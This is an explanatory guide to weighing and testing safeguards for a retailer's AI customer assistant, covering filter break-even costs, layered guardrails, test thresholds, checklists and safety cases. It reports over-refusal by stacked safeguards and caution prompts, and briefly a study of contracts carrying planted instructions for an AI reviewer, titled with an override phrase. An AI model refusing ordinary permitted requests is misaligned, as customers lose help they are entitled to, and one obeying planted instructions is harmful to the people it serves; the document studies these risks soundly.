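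Insurers also find these losses hard to price. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that they are still working out which kind of policy should cover an injury caused by AI and how much to charge for it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are now applying to use three standard exclusions. The retailer should check whether its own liability policy contains one, because if it does, the retailer may have to pay for the harm itself.

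The retailer only needs to judge whether *H* is above the break-even. Suppose ten messages in a million wrongly say that a tall wardrobe needs no wall fixing. With the 4% filter, the break-even is then €4,667 per bad answer. Most bad answers won't lead to an injury. If one in 1,000 led to a child being injured, the injury would have to cost more than about €4.7 million to justify the filter.

The filter is much easier to justify if it runs only where the risk arises. If 1% of messages are about tall furniture, checking only those raises *p* from 0.001% to 0.1% and lowers the break-even to €47. An injury would then have to cost only about €47,000 for the filter to be worth using, and a serious injury could easily cost that much. Fixed wording from the manufacturer would be better still, because it blocks nobody.

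A company that can't put a price on a harm can instead limit how many harmful messages get through. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes this for filters that consist of a general-purpose model with written instructions. The deployer sets the largest acceptable share of missed attacks, then looks for the instructions that stay within that limit and let the most legitimate messages through. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the number of harms it allows depends on how common harm is. A miss rate of 5% would let through 50 harms a month at the retailer's assumed *p* of 0.1%, but only five if harm were ten times rarer. It is easier to start with the number of harms per month that the company could defend in public and work back to a miss rate.

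### Making wrongful blocks cheaper or rarer

A filter that fails the rule may pass if the application handles flagged messages differently. When Anthropic's filter blocked biology questions to Claude Fable 5, for example, the company sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5, which kept *B* down because users still got an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. In terms of the rule, a very large *H* justified a very high *f*. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. That figure covers all switches, including justified ones.

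The retailer could similarly replace a blocked answer with the relevant page of returns rules and an offer to fetch a colleague. If this cut the average cost of a wrongful block from €1 to €0.20, the break-even for the 4% filter would fall from €47 to about €11.

Another option is to have a second, better check review whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes switching to this arrangement for the company's filters against weapons-related requests. The earlier version made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and added 23.7% to computing costs. The new version screens every exchange with a check that needs very little computing and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use and adds about 1% to computing costs. The retailer shouldn't expect an error rate that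 low from its source check, because few ordinary conversations come near weapons design, whereas many of its customers ask about returns.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a two-stage check on contracts, some of which contained planted instructions for an AI reviewer. A small model, Claude Haiku, wrongly flagged 80% of contracts with harmless text addressed to a machine. When a larger model rechecked only the flagged contracts, the false flags fell to zero, and the pair still caught 90% of the attacks. The recheck cost an extra 0.02 cents per contract. Acting on Haiku's verdict only when it was at least 95% confident worked much less well, still flagging 65% of the harmless contracts and catching 84.4% of the attacks.

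In the retailer's case, a second check would run on about 41,000 messages a month instead of a million. If it cleared 92.5% of the harmless ones, the overall wrongful-block rate would fall from 4% to 0.3%. It would probably clear a few harmful ones as well, so the retailer would have to measure *t* for the two checks together.

### Why stacked safeguards block so much

A recheck reduces wrongful blocks because a message is blocked only if both checks flag it. Many applications instead block a message if any one of several checks flags it. Five independent checks that each wrongly block 4% of good messages would together block 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%, of them. The total is lower if the checks tend to make the same mistakes, and it would stay at 4% if they all wrongly blocked exactly the same messages.

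Each additional check also has less harm left to catch. The retailer's first filter leaves 100 harmful messages a month. A second filter with the same error rates, working independently, would catch 90 of them and wrongly block another 38,362 good messages, or about 426 for each harmful message caught. Its break-even is about €448, nearly ten times that of the first.

Safeguards can also make each other worse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model and counted how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. The model alone refused 8%. Adding a system prompt that urged caution raised this to 39% but blocked nothing harmful.

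Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of the harmless prompts. The expected total from testing them separately was 60%, because they had refused many of the same prompts. Even if their errors had been independent, the total would have been 81%. The full set refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own, partly because some safeguards changed the text that others then judged.

The exact figures won't apply to a shop, because the model dates from 2023 and the prompts were written as harmless counterparts to harmful ones, which made them unusually easy to mistake for dangerous ones. But the retailer still can't calculate its total wrongful-block rate by adding up vendors' figures. It has to run ordinary requests through all the safeguards together, then switch off one safeguard at a time to see which ones help.

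### Setting thresholds before the test

Companies use the rule to decide whether to add a safeguard, and a threshold to decide whether the application, with its safeguards in place, is good enough to release. They should set thresholds before testing, but IMDA lets them adjust one afterwards if they have evidence and write down the reason. A company might tighten a threshold because the failures turned out to be worse than expected, or relax one because a later step catches the failures.

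IMDA recommends hard gates for severe or irreversible harm. For example, the threshold on benchmark tests for terrorist content or self-harm should be zero failures, and the developer fixes every known failure and tests again. Legal duties are usually hard gates too. Passing a hard gate means the developer has dealt with the failures it knows about, but IMDA acknowledges that the application may still fail in unusual cases.

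Where no absolute figure suggests itself, a company can use a comparative threshold. The application should do at least as well as the staff who did the job before, similar products, the base model on its own, or its own previous version. The retailer's might look like this:

| Failure | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that the customer is dealing with AI | None | Hard gate |
| One customer's order shown to another | None | Hard gate |
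| Refunds on one order above the cap | None | Hard gate |
| Wardrobe answer that omits the wall fixing | None | Hard gate |
| Wrong returns rule | No more often than staff who answer the same questions | Comparative |
| Valid refund request refused | No more often in broken English than in fluent English | Comparative |
| Ordinary request turned away | No more often than in the previous version | Comparative |
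| Silly reply to a deliberate provocation | At most 5% | Fixed percentage |

Comparative thresholds take more testing than hard gates, though they sound easier to meet. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate. The retailer probably can't run that many prompts for every row, so it should treat small differences between versions as ties.

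An overall percentage can also hide the failures that matter most. Litmus, which GovTech's *Litmus* page labels a proof of concept, allows 80 failures in its 1,600 prompts at the default pass mark of 95%. If the prompts were split evenly across the four categories, a chatbot could give unsafe answers to 20% of the prompts on specialised advice and still pass, as long as it made no other mistakes. This is why even one failure on a hard gate needs investigating, and why IMDA advises reading the failed answers whatever the score.

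### What a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant answers 300 wardrobe questions and mentions the wall fixing every time. It has passed the hard gate, but its true failure rate may not be zero. If it fails at a rate *q* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *q*, this gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

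After 300 clean tests, the retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on at most about 1% of such questions. With 10,000 of these questions a month, there could still be up to about 100 bad answers. To claim at most one failure in 1,000, the retailer would need about 3,000 clean tests. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number at roughly three billion. If the retailer finds a failure and fixes it, it should start counting again, because the earlier tests were run on the application before the fix.

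The same arithmetic applies to wrongful blocks. *BACGUARD* (2026), which tests a guard against unauthorized data access, reports no blocks in 1,732 legitimate requests and an upper limit of 0.22% on the wrongful-block rate. (Dividing 3 by 1,732 gives 0.17%, but some methods give a slightly higher limit.) At the retailer's volume, a rate of 0.22% would block about 2,200 legitimate messages a month. Including an upper limit is the right way to report a clean result, because finding no wrongful blocks in a sample doesn't mean the guard never makes them.

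A clean result is stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean answers multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same 520 answers raise those odds by less than 3%, because an application with either rate would nearly always pass.

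Kaur also bases the amount of testing on the cost of being wrong. Suppose releasing an unsafe application costs 100 times as much as delaying a safe one, and the higher and lower failure rates start out equally likely. A test with no failures then has to shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. For severe and very rare failures, instead of trying to prove safety by testing, a small company should rely on measures that work regardless of how often the model fails, such as fixed wording or a limit in the payment system.

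The 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests, and rewordings of one question are not fully independent. If the retailer's 300 tests are 12 questions in 25 wordings each, an assistant that handles one wording well will probably handle the other 24. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If the correlation is a modest 0.1, the 300 tests count as about 88 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run only one trial.

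The result also applies only to prompts like those tested. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean result on such a set is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will respond to ordinary customers. Similarly, if the retailer's 3,000 clean answers were all to polite questions in English, it still doesn't know how its assistant responds in French or to angry customers.

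### Recording the decision and reopening it

The retailer should keep a short record for each material risk, including risks for which it decided to add nothing. The record needs:

- the failure, and the protection already in place when the tests began
- the six inputs to the rule, each marked as measured or assumed
- the thresholds, the date on which the company set them, and the reason for any later change
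- the number of tests and failures, how many tests were rewordings, and which languages they covered
- the decision, and the name of the person who made it

Exact counts of failures and tests matter because nobody can calculate an upper limit on a harm rate from "performed well in testing". Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with both exact counts.

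The record also shows which parts of the decision to revisit when something changes.

| Event | What it may change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, or a new version of it | *p*, and how well the filters suit the model's answers | Repeat the full tests |
| New tool | *H*, because the assistant can now do more damage | Screen again and add hard gates for the tool |
| New audience or language | *p*, *f* and *B* | Write new tests from the new users' messages |
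| Incident | *p*, and sometimes *H* | Add the case to the tests and check for similar ones |

IMDA also recommends scheduled reviews using a small selection of the original tests, with more frequent reviews where information quickly goes out of date. These can catch unannounced changes. For example, a provider may update a rented model without the retailer noticing, and a weekly run of 50 old questions might be the first thing to reveal that the assistant is again giving returns rules that don't exist.

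## What such checklists miss

Every test, threshold and record so far began with a failure somebody had listed. If the six concerns leave something out, the retailer can follow the procedure carefully and never test for it. One way to find the gaps is to compare the six with other people's lists.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a longer list. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary profile for generative AI, defines 12 risks that the technology creates or makes worse. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is revising the general framework behind the profile, but the page still lists the July 2024 profile. The table matches NIST's 12 risks with the six concerns and with IMDA's five, though some of the matches are debatable.

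| NIST's risk | Among the six concerns | Among IMDA's five |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse | Undesirable content |
| False statements presented with confidence | User trust | Hallucination and inaccuracy |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Harmful content | Undesirable content |
| Data privacy | Hidden under legal compliance | Data leakage |
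| Environmental impacts | Missing | Missing |
| Harmful bias, or outputs that are all alike | Bias only | Bias in decisions, with stereotypes under undesirable content |
| Over-reliance on AI or emotional attachment to it | Partly under user trust | Missing |
| Large-scale misinformation | Partly under misuse | Partly under undesirable content |
| Hacking, by means of AI or against it | Partly under misuse | Hostile prompts, data leakage |
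| Intellectual property | Hidden under legal compliance | No heading of its own |
| Obscene or abusive images, including of children | Harmful content | Undesirable content |
| Parts and data from suppliers that nobody has checked | Missing | Missing |

Brand protection and interaction quality have no heading in either of the other lists, although IMDA does test for over-refusal.

### What drops out or hides

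Putting privacy under legal compliance makes it look like a question for a lawyer. Suppose a woman who has left a violent partner orders a bed for her new home. The partner still knows her password, signs in as her and asks the assistant where the bed is going. The retailer may have a lawful reason to hold the address, and the assistant is answering the right account. NIST notes that the sensitivity of information can depend heavily on context, and revealing an address that is trivial for most customers is dangerous for her. A team with a separate privacy heading is more likely to think of this. The team could have the assistant confirm an address the customer types in, but never reveal one.

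None of the three lists has a heading for actions, which IMDA left to its separate kit for agents. Under the six concerns, a team will probably file actions under misuse and look for attackers. But an honest customer might write "forget the lamp, where's my sofa?" and the assistant might take the phrase literally and cancel the lamp order. A filter would find nothing wrong with the assistant's polite confirmation.

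Intellectual property is also easy to overlook when a checklist puts it under compliance. NIST's heading for it covers trademarks, trade secrets and plagiarism as well as copyright. Intellectual property hardly matters for an assistant that tracks parcels, but an application that writes the retailer's product descriptions could copy a competitor's wording every day.

Checklists are even more likely to overlook people who never use the application. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It mentions faulty machine translation at borders and transcription tools that put false statements into hospital records. The asylum seeker or patient may never see the tool's output, which makes the error hard to notice and even harder to contest.

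Some harms appear only when many organisations do the same thing. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monocultures" for repeated reliance on one model in decisions such as hiring and lending, which can make many systems fail together. Suppose five shops each wrongly reject 10% of good job applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model and it makes the same errors, the chance is one in ten. Each shop's own tests would show a 10% error rate in both cases. A single shop can't fix this, but it can let rejected applicants ask for a human review.

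NIST's list also has gaps, because it covers only risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024. At that time, NIST reported research finding that LLMs gave little help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Two years later, Anthropic was worried enough about misuse to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A deployer that adopts a longer list still has to check how old it is.

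For most small teams, adding a few questions to the six concerns would be more useful than replacing them with 12 headings:

- What personal information could the application reveal, and could that put anyone in danger?
- What can it do without asking anyone, and who could undo it?
- Whose work might it copy?
- Whom could it harm who will never see the chat?
- What would happen if every similar company used the same model in the same way?
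- Which suppliers' data or components does it depend on, and has anyone checked them?

Environmental impact is the main remaining omission. The retailer can do little about it beyond choosing a smaller model when one is good enough.

### Whose interests the list serves

An assistant can do well on trust, compliance and brand while costing people money just after they have been ill. For example, the retailer might let staff extend the returns deadline for customers who have been in hospital, but the assistant never mentions this. Customers who come home too late get a friendly refusal and keep a sofa they can't use. They don't know what they missed, so they rate the chat highly and nobody posts a screenshot to complain. The chat includes a notice that they are talking to AI, and failing to mention an optional extension probably breaks no law.

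Critics of such checklists see these gaps as a predictable result of who writes them. François and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists of AI risks are biased and probably over-represent developers' views. They also argue that discussions of AI safety focus on the people who use a system or see its output, and neglect those affected by its decisions. They compare this with car safety, where a standard can protect only the driver or also child passengers and pedestrians, and a larger car that appeals to buyers may be more dangerous to everyone else on the road.

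The usual defence is that concern for the company gets safeguards funded. François and colleagues themselves observe that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk is often a key motive for adding safeguards. A manager who won't fund a bias test for its own sake may fund one to avoid a lawsuit or bad press.

Any list that a small team can act on will leave out a lot, even if the people who wrote it have nothing to sell. Despite their criticism, François and colleagues built their work on existing lists and settled on five areas: child safety, content safety, bias, privacy, and basic attacks on the model. They left effects on work, the environment and public information for later research because they wanted to concentrate on what developers could do with current tools.

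The defence is convincing about budgets but much less so about priorities. Reputation and liability put pressure on a company only when the people it harms know what happened and can get someone to listen. The customers back from hospital don't know, and a patient with a false sentence in their record may not either. The retailer can reasonably use the threat of bad publicity to get money for testing, but it should rank the failures by how badly they hurt people. For each of trust, compliance and brand, it can also ask how the assistant could pass and still leave a customer worse off, then test for that.

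### Whether checklists change what people do

Even a complete list is useless if people tick it and carry on as before. For an early study of this problem in AI, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Work on fairness often depended on individuals who pushed for it without much support. The practitioners thought a checklist could support them and turn improvised efforts into a routine. The researchers also warned that people might misuse a checklist that didn't fit their needs, and that its effect would depend heavily on the organisation's culture. The study recorded what practitioners expected and wanted, but didn't measure whether their products became fairer.

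The practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues later interviewed had all rejected some published measure of harm because it didn't fit their system. A legal requirement doesn't necessarily solve this kind of problem. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a covered tool, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies, so an outsider can't tell who is exempt and who is ignoring it.

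None of these studies compares harm before and after a checklist. Surgery has much better evidence of that kind, and it is surprisingly mixed.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require people to talk, such as having everyone in the room give their name and role.

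*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. The researchers recorded outcomes for one group of patients before each hospital introduced the checklist and for a different group afterwards. Each hospital had a local project leader, support from its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers also visited every hospital and told its local leader where it was falling short.

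Ontario did it on a far larger scale. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records to compare two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital adopted its checklist and the other starting three months after.

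| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. No hospital there had a significant change in deaths.

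One explanation is that Ontario's staff often ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of the province's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubts such figures. The results from the eight hospitals support him. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps there and found that staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and only 57% after it. Outcomes at those hospitals still improved a great deal, while Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use and saw no clear improvement.

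Another possible explanation is training. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies that added team training, or a wider safety system, had matched the results from the eight hospitals. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported using an educational programme or other special measure to introduce the checklist. If training explains the difference, its quality must have mattered more than whether hospitals provided it. Even substantial training doesn't guarantee results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study where staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate hardly changed (0.9% before and 1% after), although infections after bowel surgery fell by about half.

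Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the four wealthier hospitals in Haynes's study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But limited room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because complications at those four hospitals fell significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

The original result may also have overstated the benefit. Neither study assigned hospitals to use the checklist at random, and neither had a comparison group without it. The eight hospitals were pilot sites with motivated leaders, and any other improvement in the same months would have been credited to the checklist. But Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a halving of deaths but not a modest benefit. A checklist probably helps somewhat when it is introduced with care, but may not when hospitals are just ordered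 to use it.

The comparison with AI is loose. A surgical team repeats the same steps on every patient, most items are actions already known to help, and a hospital can count deaths. A product team may go through its list only once, before launch. "User trust" isn't an action that anyone can confirm aloud, and the retailer may never hear about most of the people its assistant misleads. The effect of the surgical checklist is still disputed after hundreds of thousands of operations, so nobody should assume that a list of six concerns makes an application safer.

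The retailer could make better use of the list by adapting an idea from surgery and holding a short meeting before each release. The person who ran the tests would read out the failures, and anyone present could stop the launch. Each answer would have to report what was tested and what failed, such as "We asked 300 wardrobe questions on Tuesday and two answers left out the wall fixing", rather than just "We considered harmful content".

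### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author breaks that claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases.

The retailer's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about orders and pay refunds of up to €50 to customers in France and California. That depends on at least four smaller claims:

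- Nobody can get more than €50 refunded on one order. The evidence is a limit in the payment system and a test of every route to a refund.
- Customers who ask about tall furniture always learn that it needs fixing to the wall. The evidence is fixed wording from the manufacturer and a test that the wording appears.
- The assistant misstates returns rules no more often than staff do. The evidence is a comparison on the same questions.
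- All of this also holds in French. If the retailer has tested only in English, it has no evidence, and the main claim fails.

A checklist can easily hide that last gap, because a team that tested in English can honestly tick every item.

Amer and colleagues give a useful outline of what a defensible assurance should contain. It should identify the rule and the outputs or actions covered, the assumptions behind any guarantee, and the evidence for whatever the guarantee doesn't cover. It should also list what the safeguard is known to block and name who will respond if someone challenges it.

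A safety case can turn into box-ticking as well. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The retailer's team will want to launch, so someone outside the team should spend an hour or two trying to disprove the main claim.

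### Outside testing and incident reports

Outsiders don't share the team's assumptions about how people will use the product. A specialist firm can try attacks that the retailer has never heard of, but the retailer pays the firm and decides what it may examine, so a clean report covers only that scope. A cheaper option is to pay a few customers who write in broken English to try returning items from dummy orders. They may find problems that the specialists miss, and they are among the people whom François and colleagues think such work tends to exclude.

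Incident reporting catches failures that nobody predicted. Only people who use the chat can see the "report this answer" button described earlier, so a neighbour whose address the assistant gave away needs another way to report it, such as an email address on the contact page. Somebody then has to log each report, decide whether to switch a feature off, and add the case to the tests.

If the fault lies in the base model, other companies using it probably have the same problem, so the retailer should tell the provider. They may not have agreed who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026, lists coordination between model developers, deployers and users as one of the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a White House order of September 2026 requires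 federal agencies to use instead of "AI", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*.) In the meantime, the retailer can put a contact name and a response time into its contract with the provider.

### Three questions about any safeguard

The six concerns mostly cover what an application might let through. Amer and colleagues pose three questions for anyone who proposes an AI system or a restriction on one, and these also cover what a safeguard takes away. They wrote the questions for policymakers, but a shop can use them just as well.

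**"What, precisely, is being assured?"** The answer should separate proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested hopes. If every refund goes through the payment system, the €50 cap is a guarantee. A 90% catch rate for misleading answers would be a measurement once the retailer had tested the source check. Expecting the same rate next year, with new products and a new model, is a hope. A sentence such as "our assistant has guardrails" doesn't distinguish between the three.

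**"What might the restriction cost us?"** A wrongful-block rate of 4% doesn't show which answers customers lost. Most might be about lamp colours, or a few might be about a product recall. Amer and colleagues point out that telling people about a filter doesn't tell them what it withheld, so their consent to it means little. A filter that blocks angry messages may also block the complaints that would have revealed it was blocking too much, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that it works. The weekly samples of blocked conversations help to catch this.

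**"Who can question and repair the system?"** The answer has to be a named person who can change the rule or switch the assistant off, even on a Saturday night, and not just somebody to blame afterwards. Amer and colleagues add that an official complaints route does little good if the people who notice a fault can't make themselves heard. For the retailer, those people include customers who don't write well.

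The questions have no pass mark, so a company could answer all three honestly and still launch something dangerous. People could also use the second as an excuse to oppose any safeguard, since every filter might withhold something important. Amer and colleagues accept that restrictions are sometimes right and ask only that nobody assume they are harmless. The retailer can settle most such arguments by estimating the cost of wrongful blocks, as it did for the source check.

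### What the additions cost, and when the short list is enough

The costs below are rough guesses for a business like the retailer, which already has its test results and decision records.

| Addition | Likely cost | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra questions on the list | An hour | Privacy, actions, copyright and people outside the chat | Someone still has to test the answers |
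| Short safety case | Two or three days, plus updates | Shows which claims have no evidence | Its authors usually want to launch |
| Outside testing | A few hundred euros for customers' time, thousands for a specialist firm | Finds what the team overlooks | Covers only what the retailer agreed to |
| Incident reporting | Half a day to set up, then about an hour a week | Finds failures nobody predicted | People who don't know they were harmed won't report it |
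| Amer and colleagues' questions | Less than an hour per safeguard | Counts what the safeguard takes away | No pass mark |

The six concerns and the extra questions are enough when the application only produces text that its users can easily check, doesn't help decide what happens to anyone, and doesn't reveal information its users couldn't already see. The retailer's internal summariser meets these conditions, so a two-page safety case for it would probably cost more to write than it saved by preventing errors.

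The public assistant doesn't fully meet any of them, because it pays out money, many customers can't check what it tells them about returns, and it can see everyone's orders. The retailer should set up incident reporting before launch, because it is cheap and the assistant will make mistakes that no test predicted. It should also answer the three questions for each safeguard and write a short safety case covering refunds, customer data and tall furniture. The retailer can wait to hire a specialist firm until it raises the refund cap or gives the assistant another tool, unless its own testers keep finding new ways to get money out of the assistant.
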